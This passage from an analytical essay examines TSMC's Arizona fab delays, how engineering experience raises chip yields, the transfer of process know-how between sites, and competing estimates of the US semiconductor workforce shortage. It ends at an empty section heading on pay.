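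In Kumamoto, Sony helped with permits, and its image-sensor plant stood next door. An analyst at TrendForce credited Sony's two decades in the area with building up the suppliers and infrastructure that kept TSMC on schedule. Arizona had fewer suppliers and less infrastructure. Chemicals there cost five times as much as in Taiwan, and TSMC shipped sulphuric acid across the Pacific to Los Angeles, then trucked it to Arizona. This certainly raised costs, but it is less clear that it delayed the opening.

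Subsidies probably matter less. Japan allocated ¥476 billion to the first Kumamoto fab, according to Fortune (2024), about half its cost. The United States awarded $6.6 billion for three fabs costing $65 billion, and finalized the award only in November 2024, when the first fab was already starting production. But TSMC held $48 billion in cash and securities in mid-2023, so it did not need to wait for a grant before hiring installers.

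Gordon suggests that a weak chip market may also have contributed to the delay. TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% in 2023, and a company with spare capacity loses little by opening a fab late. But this explanation fits Kumamoto less well. On the July 2023 call, Wei agreed that almost every product except AI chips would see some weakness, yet Liu described the Japanese fab as on track. Sony was an owner and a customer there, which may have made TSMC more eager to finish it quickly.

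TSMC also had a reason to stress the lack of American skills in 2023, because it was asking the US government for visas. A labour shortage still probably accounts for at least a few months of the delay. Liu was specific about which workers were missing, and the fab started production ahead of its revised date after specialists arrived from Taiwan. The rest of the delay could easily be due to permits and inexperienced suppliers, and no published breakdown separates these causes.

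### The effect on AI chips

The delay probably reduced the world's supply of accelerators very little. On the call where Liu announced it, Wei told an analyst who asked about the AI chip shortage that TSMC had no problem making the wafers. He said the shortage was in CoWoS packaging, which he expected to stay tight until towards the end of 2024. Even if Arizona had opened at the start of 2024, its extra wafers would have had to wait for packaging in Taiwan.

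Patel and colleagues report that most of Arizona's early output was Apple phone processors and small AMD dies rather than AI accelerators, while the large Nvidia processors came from Tainan. An Arizona fab that took Apple's orders could have freed some capacity in Taiwan for Nvidia, but that would have helped only if wafers had been scarce. Skilled labour therefore limited the Arizona fab for a time, but not AI compute. The same delay in 2026 would do more harm, because TSMC is now adding 3-nanometre fabs as fast as it can to meet demand.

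### Pay disputes and working culture

In July 2023, the month of Liu's announcement, union electricians in Arizona lost their incentive pay and 50 of them quit, according to a report in *The American Prospect* that Ars Technica summarised. TSMC restored the pay a week later. It also offered the contractor 25 non-union workers from Taiwan, but the contractor refused because it hired only through the union. Some electricians suspected that TSMC wanted to replace them.

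One explanation for cutting pay during a labour shortage is that TSMC was short of people who had installed chipmaking machines, not of electricians in general. But hook-up needs electricians too, and the union argued that TSMC would keep struggling to recruit until it paid more. In Kumamoto, by contrast, Kajima's recruiters paid two-thirds above the normal rate and ended up with more workers than they needed. Paying such a premium was cheaper in Japan, where construction workers earned about $13 an hour on average, compared with $24 in Arizona. Liu admitted on the July call that overseas labour costs were a little higher than TSMC had expected.

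Wei said in 2025 that half of the construction workers on the Arizona project had come from Texas, which meant paying for their moves and accommodation. Higher pay could attract these workers to Phoenix, but it couldn't quickly increase the number of people experienced in installing TSMC's machines.

Safety was a grievance as well as pay. Critics accused TSMC of building at an unsafe speed, and a worker died during construction, according to AppleInsider. TSMC later signed an agreement with the unions, promising to rely more on local workers and to invest in training and safety (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC and Arizona labor unions come to agreement*).

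The engineers who would run the fab had different complaints. Gordon quotes one who wrote on the employer-review site Glassdoor that twelve-hour days were standard and weekend shifts common. TSMC required engineers to train in Taiwan for up to 18 months, and some clashed with managers there. Liu told shareholders in 2023 that people unwilling to be on duty should not work in the industry. Online reviews mostly come from people with strong feelings, and Gordon doesn't say how many engineers resigned.

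Even a moderate rate of resignations would be expensive with such long training. In a workforce of constant size,

share of staff in training = training time ÷ average length of employment

If engineers train for 18 months and stay for an average of three years, half of them are in training at any time. If they stay for an average of six years, a quarter are. Doubling the average stay therefore gives a company 50% more trained engineers with the same headcount.

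Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, considers the Taiwanese approach to work an advantage. He said in 2023 that if a machine breaks at one in the morning in Taiwan, it is working again by two, whereas in the US the repair would wait until the next day (Taipei Times, 2023). Chang based this comparison on his years at Texas Instruments, which he left in 1983. A fab with night shifts, like those Micron plans in New York, can repair machines promptly without calling engineers in from home, but it needs more staff to cover every shift.

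TSMC's reputation in Arizona may be improving. Lee (2026), in *TSMC expansion strengthens Arizona's talent pull as advanced manufacturing shifts west*, reports that the expansion is attracting workers, and cites local estimates that around 100,000 people move to Arizona each year. Most of them presumably don't come to work in the chip industry, so the figure is weak evidence of how many engineers TSMC can hire or keep.

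### A one-time cost?

If the 2023 delay came mainly from starting in a new place, the second Arizona fab should be easier to equip, and so far it seems to be. According to a transcript published by Zhang Yaqi (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Wei told investors in October 2026 that the building was complete, that crews were installing the machines and that production would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan. Monica Chen (2026) had reported in July, in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, that equipment would start moving in during the fourth quarter of 2026. If both dates hold, TSMC will go from the first machines to production in 7 to 11 months, compared with 22 to 24 months at the first fab.

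That would be a large improvement, though the second fab's production date is still a target and a symbolic early delivery may have inflated the figure for the first. Counting from July 2023, a more cautious starting date, the first fab took 15 to 17 months, so the second would still be considerably faster.

However, "ahead of plan" refers to a revised plan. TSMC began the second fab around the end of 2022 and originally expected production in 2026. By November 2024 the expected date was 2028, according to NIST. Even if the fab opens in the third quarter of 2027, it will have taken about four and a half years, a year longer than the first. Taipei Times attributed the early delays at both fabs to clashes with unions and slow subsidies. But TSMC could also choose how fast to build, and it had good reason to hurry only once AI demand had grown. Installation time is therefore a better test than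 total time of whether the workforce has learned the job.

TSMC's first American venture gives some support to the idea of a one-time cost. In 1996 the company and three of its customers founded WaferTech, a fab in Camas, Washington. Chang later recalled problems with costs, people and culture. Patel and colleagues write that it took four years to get operations running normally, and that profit margins stayed 20 to 25 per cent (or percentage points) below those on the same products in Taiwan.

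 The disruption ended, but the extra cost of producing in the US did not.

Arizona's advantage will also depend on keeping its crews together. TSMC plans to start moving machines into the third fab in September 2027, just as the second is due to begin production, so installers could go straight from one to the other. Work on a fifth phase began on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*. Ohio's building unions want this kind of continuous work from Intel.

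A new site would lose some of this benefit. Wei confirmed in October that TSMC was assessing locations outside Arizona, including Texas. Many of the builders who learned the work in Phoenix came from Texas and might be glad to go home. But TSMC would again have to deal with new local authorities and suppliers, and it would need experienced installers to lead the work.

Those installers are in demand elsewhere too. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, and over the next few years it plans to build 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. When a rumour spread in 2025 that TSMC might build in the United Arab Emirates, Patel and colleagues pointed out that such a project could have slowed work in Arizona, because a limited number of Taiwanese engineers can start up a foreign fab. Local crews in Phoenix now reduce the dependence on those engineers. But machines may run short before installers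 do, since TSMC's finance chief said in October that the supply of equipment was tight.

The second fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona should allow a fairer comparison than the first pair. TSMC originally planned to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips at the second Kumamoto fab, starting by the end of 2027. It now plans to make 3-nanometre chips there, the same generation as at the second Arizona fab, and expects production in 2028. Because the two fabs will use more similar processes, comparing the time each takes from the first machines to production should give better evidence of the effects of labour, permits and suppliers.

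## Raising the yield: what experienced engineers contribute

Early in the production of a new memory chip, as much as 90% of a fab's output can be faulty, and experience can bring that below 10% (Irwin and Klenow, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, 1994).

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a chip. The share of chips that work is then

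Y = exp(−A·D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. An average chip has A·D defects, and the formula gives the probability that a chip has none. The processor dies in large AI accelerators cover about 8 cm², while a phone processor covers about 1 cm².

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
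| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Cutting defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the output of phone chips by a tenth but more than doubles the output of large AI chips from the same machines. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 large dies. The improvement raises its output from about 120,000 working chips a month to about 270,000. If a shortage of engineers delays the improvement by three months, the fab makes roughly 450,000 fewer working chips.

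In practice the loss is smaller, because companies sell many partly defective chips with the faulty units switched off. Nvidia's H100 design, for example, has 144 processing units, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 active. If every chip could survive one defect, yields would be 52% at the higher defect density and 81% at the lower, so halving the defects would raise output by about half. Real chips fall between this case and one where any defect ruins the chip, because a defect in the circuits that all the units share is still fatal. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched than the formula predicts.

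Advanced packaging has much less room for improvement. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98%, so even a perfect yield would add only about 2% to output. Packaging engineers can contribute more by getting new lines running.

### Finding the cause of a defect

A chip can fail because a particle landed on it, or because a manufacturing step went outside its tolerance and, for example, left a layer slightly too thick. The second kind of failure is the more serious problem in new processes, according to *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996).

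Engineers inspect wafers between steps and map the defects. A long scratch suggests a problem with handling, while a ring of bad chips near the edge may come from a machine that treats the wafer unevenly. Engineers also compare failures in the final electrical tests with records of which machines processed each wafer. If wafers from one etching chamber fail more often, they run test wafers through it, change a setting and measure again. TSMC's Arizona site has a department for reducing defects and improving inspection, according to a TSMC job advertisement.

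Finding the cause of a defect is slow because it may lie in two steps that each look normal but interact badly, and an advanced wafer can take about three months to pass through the fab. Experience helps engineers decide what to test first. Suppose a fault has 20 possible causes and each takes two weeks to test. Testing them in random order takes about 21 weeks on average, while an engineer who has seen similar faults and can narrow the list to four needs about five weeks.

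Much of this experience is tacit knowledge. Appleyard and colleagues found that written specifications often covered a single step and left out the failed experiments behind the final recipe. Those details stayed in an engineer's notebook or memory, so companies sent people along with the documents when they moved a process.

Adding engineers does not speed up the search indefinitely, because experiments also need wafers and machine time. One company that Appleyard and colleagues studied had only one each of several critical machines in its development fab, so experiments had to queue. The team considered the wait a major obstacle.

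### What studies of learning have measured

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data on prices and shipments for seven generations of memory chips, made by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each company's costs from the market price, its market share and an assumed model of competition. They then tested how costs fell as companies gained experience, which they defined as

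E = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of foreign firms

with all output counted from the start of that generation. Costs fell by about 20% on average each time experience doubled. The averages for α and γ were 0.28 and 0.32, so a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it made little difference whether the rival was foreign.

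Even so, each company learned a lot from its rivals as a group, because together they made far more chips than it did. If a company has made 10% of the world's output, its own production contributes 10 units of experience and everyone else's contributes about 27. A newcomer that has made nothing would have 30 units from other companies' production, compared with the established company's total of 37, and under the model its costs would be only 7% higher. Such a small gap is hard to believe for a company that has never run a fab. The data include only companies that managed to ship chips, so they don't measure how hard it is to get that far.

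The study also had no data on individual plants and could not show how knowledge passed between companies. Engineers may have carried it when they changed jobs, or companies may have traded it through joint ventures.

The evidence conflicts on how long experience stays useful. Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over from one generation of chips to the next in only two of seven cases, and weakly even then. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found this carryover to be pervasive in another type of memory chip, the EPROM. If Gruber's result is the better guide to modern processors, companies that have made advanced chips for years will still have an advantage over newcomers when the next generation arrives. Both studies found that companies learn mainly from their own production.

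In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) separate the effect of engineers' work on yield from the effect of the number of wafers made. They used records of defects in new processes, which companies had supplied to a project at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that yields rose because engineers deliberately ran experiments and solved problems, and that extra volume alone did not explain the improvement. They also found that introducing a new process slowed learning on older processes in the same fab, because it took engineers away from them.

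This is good evidence that engineers can be a binding constraint during a ramp, when the fab already has its machines and wafers. The effect can also last. In the Berkeley data, fabs that started a process with many defects found it very hard to catch up with those that started with few, especially on the most advanced processes.

Companies nevertheless have a reason to start production before a process is ready. Appleyard and colleagues simulated the costs for eight producers of one memory chip and found that being late to market cost more than starting with poor yields, because prices fell so quickly. A company that starts early therefore leaves more problems for its production engineers to solve.

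TSMC is now asking its engineers to do several of these jobs at once. In October 2026 it was ramping up 2-nanometre production at several fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, adding 3-nanometre fabs in three countries and preparing its next process, A14, for trial production in 2027, according to Zhang's transcript. It was also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. If Hatch and Mowery's result still holds, even the projects in different buildings compete for the same experienced people.

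The kind of experience matters too. Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, found that chipmakers learned more slowly when they hired people with experience elsewhere in the industry. They learned faster when they screened recruits carefully, set education requirements and trained their staff. Companies with high turnover did significantly worse than their rivals.

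One explanation is that much of an engineer's skill applies to a particular company's machines and methods, and newcomers have to unlearn some of their old habits. But poor yields could instead be the cause, since a company that has them may lose staff and hire from outside. If the first explanation is right, poaching is wasteful for the industry, because a veteran's old employer loses more than the new one gains. It would also mean Chinese chipmakers get only part of TSMC's know-how when they hire its former engineers.

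### Moving know-how to another site

Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge is lost whenever a process moves, because that knowledge applies only where engineers developed it. New processes did better when the development and production fabs were close together and had identical equipment.

Intel went furthest in keeping equipment identical, with a method it called "copy exactly". Its engineers matched even the length of pipes and the position of machines. At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), the economist David Mowery said this amounted to admitting that nobody fully understood the process. If engineers don't know which details matter, the safest choice is to copy them all. Copying also makes faults easier to find, because when two lines give different results, the cause must be one of the few remaining differences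 between them. Intel once traced a subtle fault this way to a typing error in a recipe.

Appleyard and colleagues compared two chipmakers, both given pseudonyms, that moved new processes into large fabs. One of them, "Supreme Technologies", tried to change about 90% of the steps at once, when 50% to 55% was more usual. After 18 months it reorganised the development team and kept only one of the original members. No more than six months before the move, it also switched to a different receiving fab, which used wafers of a different size. The process was ready about a year late.

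"Multiplex Electronics" kept at least 70% of its process steps from one generation to the next. It developed each process in a commercial-scale fab so that it could find problems that appear only at high volume. Staff from the receiving fab worked there for six months to a year, then took the process back to their own fab with a binder describing known patterns of failure. A transfer team of 20 to 30 people then ran more than 200 test wafers partly in one fab and partly in the other. The company expected the new fab's yield to be within 1% of the original's.

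Multiplex took about six years to put its copying policy fully into effect, so a new company can't simply buy one. The policy may also force fabs to scrap machines early to stay identical, and engineers who can't change anything without a committee's approval may become less inventive or leave.

In Arizona, TSMC copied an existing fab, trained recruits in Taiwan and brought in specialists, an approach that resembles Multiplex's. This lets a company open a fab where there are few experienced engineers, but people in Taiwan have to spend time teaching recruits while running their own fabs.

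### Arizona's yields

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, said that the yield in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields* (2024). The fab was still making engineering wafers, which companies use to test a process before volume production. Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan* reported that the fab had started making these wafers in April and that C.C. Wei called the yield "very good".

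How much a four-point lead in yield reflects fewer defects depends on the size of the chip. Under the simple model, going from 90% to 94% on a 1 cm² chip requires cutting defects by about 41%, while going from 45% to 49% on an 8 cm² chip requires cutting them by only 11%. A new fab with new machines might also get a high yield on a small number of wafers that engineers watch closely.

Later statements were more modest. TSMC's annual report for 2024 called Arizona's yields comparable to Taiwan's. Wang and Kuo report in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands* that Wei said in January 2026 that key metrics in Arizona were approaching the Taiwanese level. "Approaching" implies that some still fell short, though Wei may have meant costs or production speed as well as yield.

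Even a yield equal to Taiwan's is strong evidence against the idea that only a Taiwanese workforce in Taiwan can make advanced chips. The Arizona fab reached that yield in the year it began volume production. But it was running a process that engineers in Taiwan had already spent years debugging, with help from many of TSMC's own people. Its success shows that TSMC can move know-how between its own sites. Another company might not be able to build the same know-how in Phoenix by hiring local engineers.

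The Arizona fab has since moved on to harder products. In July 2026 it produced some of the first American-made Nvidia GB300 processors, though they still had to go to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). Their dies are close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The yield on these dies would be a much better test of the Arizona workforce than the 2024 figure.

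### Large workforces with poor yields

A fab needs more than experienced engineers to achieve good yields. Intel had more than 100,000 employees in 2018 and had led the industry for decades, yet its 10-nanometre process, originally due around 2016, did not reach volume production until 2019 because yields improved too slowly.

Intel had set itself the very difficult target of fitting about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area without extreme-ultraviolet lithography. It therefore had to build up some patterns in four or more passes, each of which could introduce defects. Like Supreme Technologies, Intel had changed too much at once, and its engineers had to solve many new problems that affected one another. More engineers might have helped, but a less ambitious design would probably have helped more.

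Samsung also had a large and experienced workforce. In 2022 it became the first company to produce 3-nanometre chips, using a new transistor design, while TSMC kept its older one for that generation. Press reports over the next few years described low yields, and most large customers chose TSMC. Samsung doesn't publish its yields, so the evidence is weaker than for Intel. Customers might also have avoided Samsung because it competes with some of them in phones and other products.

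These cases suggest that a company's skill depends on more than the number of experienced people it employs. Appleyard and colleagues similarly concluded in the 1990s that the skills belonged to organisations as much as to individuals, and that hiring a rival's best process engineers might be necessary but would not be enough. TSMC's advantage includes its engineers' experience, but also its habit of changing processes in manageable steps and a large volume of orders to learn from.

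Intel and Samsung both had thousands of engineers and still struggled to raise yields, which suggests that a company with few would find it even harder. Their struggles therefore don't show that engineers are plentiful.

### Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in August 2022 with government support, is trying to make leading-edge logic chips, which Japan had not made for many years. It started with no fab and very few employees. The company recruited veterans of the older Japanese chip industry and sent about 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn IBM's 2-nanometre process. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and announced working 2-nanometre transistors that July.

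That was quick, and it suggests that a small group can learn an advanced process in two or three years if an experienced partner teaches it. But a good yield is much harder to achieve than a working transistor, because an 8 cm² processor contains tens of billions of transistors and faults in a tiny fraction of them can ruin it.

IBM's help is also limited, because the company gave up its chip factories in 2015. It can teach Rapidus how to make the transistors, but has no recent experience of making them in large numbers. According to Appleyard and colleagues, a production fab can process up to ten times as many wafers as a development fab, and engineers often have to change how they calibrate and maintain the machines to handle the higher volume. Rapidus will have to learn how to run the machines at that volume mostly by itself.

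Rapidus aims to start mass production in 2027. If it then achieves competitive yields on large chips, forecasters should expect new chipmakers to need fewer veterans than TSMC's history suggests. A failure would be harder to interpret, since Rapidus could also fail for lack of customers or money.

### Who would run Terafab?

TSMC's position on a planned plant in Texas suggests how much it values its operating know-how. Elon Musk's companies are planning Terafab, a project to make chips for cars, robots and AI data centres in space. On 15 October 2026 Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the plant's capacity. According to Zhang, he was open to different forms of ownership and cooperation but said that TSMC must operate the fab.

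Musk had wanted his own companies to build and run it. According to Park Ji-eun's October 2026 article on Wei's condition, he said a week earlier that TSMC could sublet part of the site. He planned to start with standard machines, modify them to process more wafers, and build custom ones wherever production got stuck. This is almost the opposite of copying a working fab exactly. It might eventually produce a better factory, but every modified machine gives engineers another possible cause to check when yields are low.

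Park reports that people in the industry fear a customer could absorb a chipmaker's know-how and become a competitor, although Wei did not mention this. TSMC may also simply be using its strong position. Monica Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources saw the October call as an assertion of bargaining power. Either way, TSMC was willing to negotiate ownership of the plant but not control of its operation.

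Musk might let TSMC build and operate the Terafab after all, according to a report by the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes cited in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026). That could shorten the project, which one veteran analyst expected to take five to ten years (*Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

TSMC would gain a building and perhaps some of Musk's money, but it already held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. It would still have to find experienced engineers for Texas while staffing its new fabs in Arizona, Japan and Taiwan.

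## How large the US worker shortage is

The American chip industry will be 67,000 workers short by 2030, according to a widely quoted forecast in *Chipping Away* (2023), by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics. The National Landscape Analysis puts the shortage at 127,000 to 157,000. The consultancy McKinsey published that analysis in July 2026 with the SEMI Foundation and the National Network for Microelectronics Education (NNME), a federally funded training network.

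Both figures are projected shortfalls, not counts of vacant posts. They subtract the forecast supply of workers, at current rates of training and hiring, from forecast demand. Because the two studies use very different methods, the higher figure doesn't show that the shortage has grown since 2023.

### Where the 67,000 comes from

Oxford Economics estimated that the chip industry had 345,000 US jobs at the start of 2023, including 109,000 in chip design and design software. It expected employment to grow by 4.2% a year, adding about 115,000 jobs by 2030, 85,000 of them technical. It said that 67,000 of the 115,000 new jobs, or 58%, might go unfilled.

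That comparison is misleading, because Oxford Economics didn't calculate the 67,000 from new jobs alone. It also included 153,000 openings for people to replace technical workers who leave, then multiplied the total by a gap rate for the whole American economy:

shortfall = (new jobs + replacements) × economy-wide gap rate

| | New jobs | Replacements | Gap rate | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
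| Technicians | 42,600 | 91,700 | 20% | 26,400 |
| Engineers | 28,900 | 40,100 | 39% | 27,300 |
| Computer scientists | 13,200 | 21,300 | 39% | 13,400 |

The shortfall of 67,000 is therefore 28% of 238,000 openings. Applying the same rates only to the new jobs would give a shortfall of about 25,000. Most of the computer scientists work in chip design, so they have little to do with fabs.

The gap rates are open to question too. For technicians, Oxford Economics compared 69,000 openings a year across the economy with the 56,000 people a year who finish a relevant course. This assumes every opening needs someone with a relevant certificate or degree. But Karsten and Koslosky report that 82% of technician and operator jobs at American chip plants required no more than a high school diploma in 2022. If employers filled one in five technician openings with people without a relevant qualification,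 the gap would disappear.

To estimate the shortage of engineers, Oxford Economics started with 133,000 graduates a year and subtracted 24,000 foreign graduates who leave the country. It then assumed that 38% of the rest work as engineers, which leaves 41,000 people for 67,000 openings. The 38% comes from a survey of people with engineering degrees, so someone who worked as an engineer for 20 years and then became a fab manager lowers the estimated share of new graduates who will become engineers. McKinsey assumes that 52% of engineering graduates take engineering jobs. With that figure, the share of openings left unfilled would fall from 39% to 16%, and the chip industry's shortfall of engineers would fall from 27,300 to about 11,000.

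Even a correct national rate might not apply to chipmakers. If the economy has too few electrical engineers, the companies that pay best can still fill their jobs, leaving other employers short of workers.

### Where the 127,000 comes from

McKinsey works from the planned factories instead of from economy-wide rates. Its method is roughly

shortfall = new capacity × workers per unit of capacity − graduates × share who join the industry

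In an earlier estimate, set out in *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024), McKinsey used staffing benchmarks to calculate that announced fabs with capacity for 2.9 million wafers would need 107,000 full-time workers between 2020 and 2029, or about 37 for every 1,000 wafers. It assumed that the number of graduates would grow by 2% a year, that 52% of engineering graduates would take engineering jobs, and that 3% of those would join the chip industry. That comes to only about 1,500 new engineers a year, according to McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap*.

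The 2026 edition of McKinsey's study estimates that the US chip industry will need 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030: 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists (Quinn, *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*). McKinsey expects a supply of 62,000, which would leave 127,000 jobs unfilled.

The upper figure of 157,000 probably assumes that federal training programmes supply no workers. McKinsey expects programmes funded by the CHIPS Act to provide about 31,000 workers, and without them the shortfall would be 158,000, which matches the upper figure apart from rounding. McKinsey built the range in its 2024 edition the same way, and the low end assumed that the programmes would deliver everything they promised.

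If that reading is right, the two editions can be compared line by line:

| | 2024 edition, to 2029 | 2026 edition, to 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers needed | just over 160,000 | 189,000 |
| Supply without CHIPS programmes | about 15,000 | about 32,000 |
| Supply from CHIPS programmes | 87,000 | about 30,000 |
| Shortfall if the programmes succeed | 59,000 | 127,000 |
| Shortfall if they fail | 146,000 | 157,000 |

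The lower estimate more than doubled in two years, mainly because McKinsey now expects far less from the federal programmes, rather than because of new fab announcements. The need for workers rose by less than 30,000, and the ordinary supply rose by about 17,000.

### How far the result moves

Construction delays would greatly reduce the shortfall. If the 189,000 jobs were spread evenly over the five years, at about 38,000 a year, and every project slipped by two years, only 113,000 of those jobs would exist by the end of 2030. With supply still at 62,000, the shortfall would be 51,000 instead of 127,000. It would be smaller still if most of the jobs come late in the period, and Quinn reports that McKinsey expects demand to accelerate after 2027.

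A two-year delay is realistic. Micron's first New York fab has already been delayed by two years, and Intel's in Ohio by at least five. McKinsey presumably allowed for both delays, since the companies had announced them before July 2026, but it could not allow for later ones.

A delay postpones most of the shortage. By the end of 2032 all 189,000 jobs would exist, and two more years of supply at the same rate would bring the number of workers to 87,000. The shortfall would then be 102,000, assuming companies had announced no further plants.

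Doubling the share of engineering graduates who join the chip industry would close only a small part of the shortfall. McKinsey's figure of 1,500 engineers joining a year implies about 96,000 engineering graduates a year, or 500,000 over five years with some growth. Quinn puts the share who join at about 3% of engineering graduates, but the 2024 edition gave it as 3% of those who took engineering jobs, or about 1.6% of all engineering graduates. Each extra percentage point of all engineering graduates would supply 5,000 engineers over the five years. If the current share is 3%, doubling it would reduce the shortfall from 127,000 to 112,000. If it is 1.6%, doubling it would add only about 8,000 engineers.

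*Chip worker shortfall endangers US factory revival* (Eastland and Smillie) reports that engineers account for 60% of the projected unfilled jobs, or about 76,000. Filling all of these with new graduates would require 18% of the country's engineering graduates to join the chip industry. That is hard to imagine, but companies can also recruit from similar industries, such as aerospace. McKinsey treats such recruitment as a way to close the gap and doesn't include it in the supply, so its shortfall estimate leaves out one of the first things an employer would try.

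### Who made the estimates

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which commissioned the 2023 study, represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue. The study recommends public support for technician training, more science and engineering education, and easier immigration for foreign graduates. All three would help SIA's members hire workers, and taxpayers would pay much of the cost.

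The 2026 study has a similar problem. The SEMI Foundation, the workforce arm of the trade association SEMI, operates the NNME. The CHIPS Act gave the National Science Foundation $200 million for workforce programmes, including the NNME, through 2027. According to TechEd Magazine, each of the network's first four regional hubs may receive up to $20 million over five years. Eastland and Smillie report that the study recommends continued funding, and SEMI cited the projected shortfall when it announced the hubs. McKinsey sells advice to companies that face the problems it describes.

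Both studies' sponsors benefit from a large total, and the totals depend on choices about growth, replacements and who counts as supply. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Oxford Economics published its method in enough detail for outsiders to check it. It also modelled slower growth, which would add 54,000 jobs instead of 115,000, but called that outcome unlikely.

Other estimates of demand are lower. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security expected the industry to need 70,000 more workers by 2032, according to Karsten and Koslosky. Companies had announced about 44,000 new jobs by July 2023, though more projects have followed.

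### Employment since 2023

US chip factories cut jobs in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing* series shows that they had 203,900 jobs in 2023, 204,100 in 2024 and 194,200 in 2025. If employment had grown by 4.2% a year from 2023, as Oxford Economics expected, they would have had about 221,000 jobs in 2025, or 27,000 more than they did.

Employment in the wider category that includes circuit boards and other electronic components began to fall earlier. It dropped from about 401,000 jobs in early 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026, according to Amtec's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026). Most of this decline probably happened outside chip factories, since their employment held steady until 2025, though people often cite it as evidence about chipmakers.

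Employment can fall even during a shortage, because a company that can't replace the people who leave will shrink. Amtec, a staffing company, argues that chipmakers kept hiring through 2024 and 2025 while resignations and retirements reduced their headcount. Amtec has an interest in hiring looking difficult, but heavy turnover plausibly explains part of the fall in employment.

A worker shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Intel, the largest American chipmaker, was laying people off. It announced in August 2024 that it would cut about 15,000 jobs worldwide, and in July 2025 it said it would end the year with a core workforce of about 75,000. In Oregon, where Intel has its main research fabs, employment in chips and components fell from 26,400 in December 2025 to 25,400 in March 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics and St. Louis Fed. Their data do not separate Intel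 from other employers.

Intel's layoffs made experienced workers available just as other companies were staffing new plants. But those laid off included managers and office staff, who can't maintain etching machines, and an engineer in Oregon may not want to move to Phoenix. So Intel didn't lack staff overall, but a fab in another state could still have been short of particular specialists.

The CHIPS Act seems to have made the decline smaller. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) compares counties with chip plants to similar counties without them. It estimates that the Act created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the core chip sector, though it describes the national total as a rough calculation. The estimate is relative to what would have happened without the Act, so total employment could still fall.

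Hiring has recently picked up. American makers of chips and other electronic components added 3,000 jobs in November 2026, according to official figures reported by the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026). One month is weak evidence, but this pace would add 36,000 jobs a year. McKinsey expects the industry to need 38,000 workers a year but to find only about 12,000. If the industry keeps adding 3,000 jobs a month through 2027, and chip plants account for most of the increase, McKinsey will have badly underestimated the supply of workers.

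### Vacancies and job advertisements

The most direct measure of a past shortage is an estimate, cited by Karsten and Koslosky, that American chip manufacturing was about 13,000 workers short in 2022, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians and tradespeople. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, chip factories added only 2,900 jobs over the next two years, then lost 9,900 in the third. The industry apparently stopped needing many of those 13,000 people before it hired them, which fits the weak chip market of 2023.

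Job advertisements are harder to interpret. Karsten and Koslosky found 3,441 American postings for semiconductor manufacturing jobs between January 2023 and April 2025, or about 120 a month. The SEMI Foundation advertises more than 60,000 chip industry openings on its ChipPath website.

The difference comes largely from what each count includes. Karsten and Koslosky searched only for companies that run fabs, kept only production-related occupations, and required each advertisement to mention a manufacturing step. Few postings from TSMC or Samsung met their criteria, although both were building large plants. One advertisement can also cover several jobs. ChipPath includes more than 1,100 companies, compared with 31 in Karsten and Koslosky's sample, and most of the 1,100 can't be running fabs. The strict count is too low to measure total hiring, and the 60,000 figure is a poor guide to how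 many people fabs need.

Job postings are more useful for following a trend. Revelio Labs' *Is the Chips Act Achieving Its Objectives?* (2025) found that the US share of postings by the main recipients of the Act's funding rose after Congress passed it and then declined. Taiwan's share grew, partly because of TSMC. US vacancies therefore don't appear to have been piling up, although a company may stop advertising jobs it has given up on filling.

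### What pay shows

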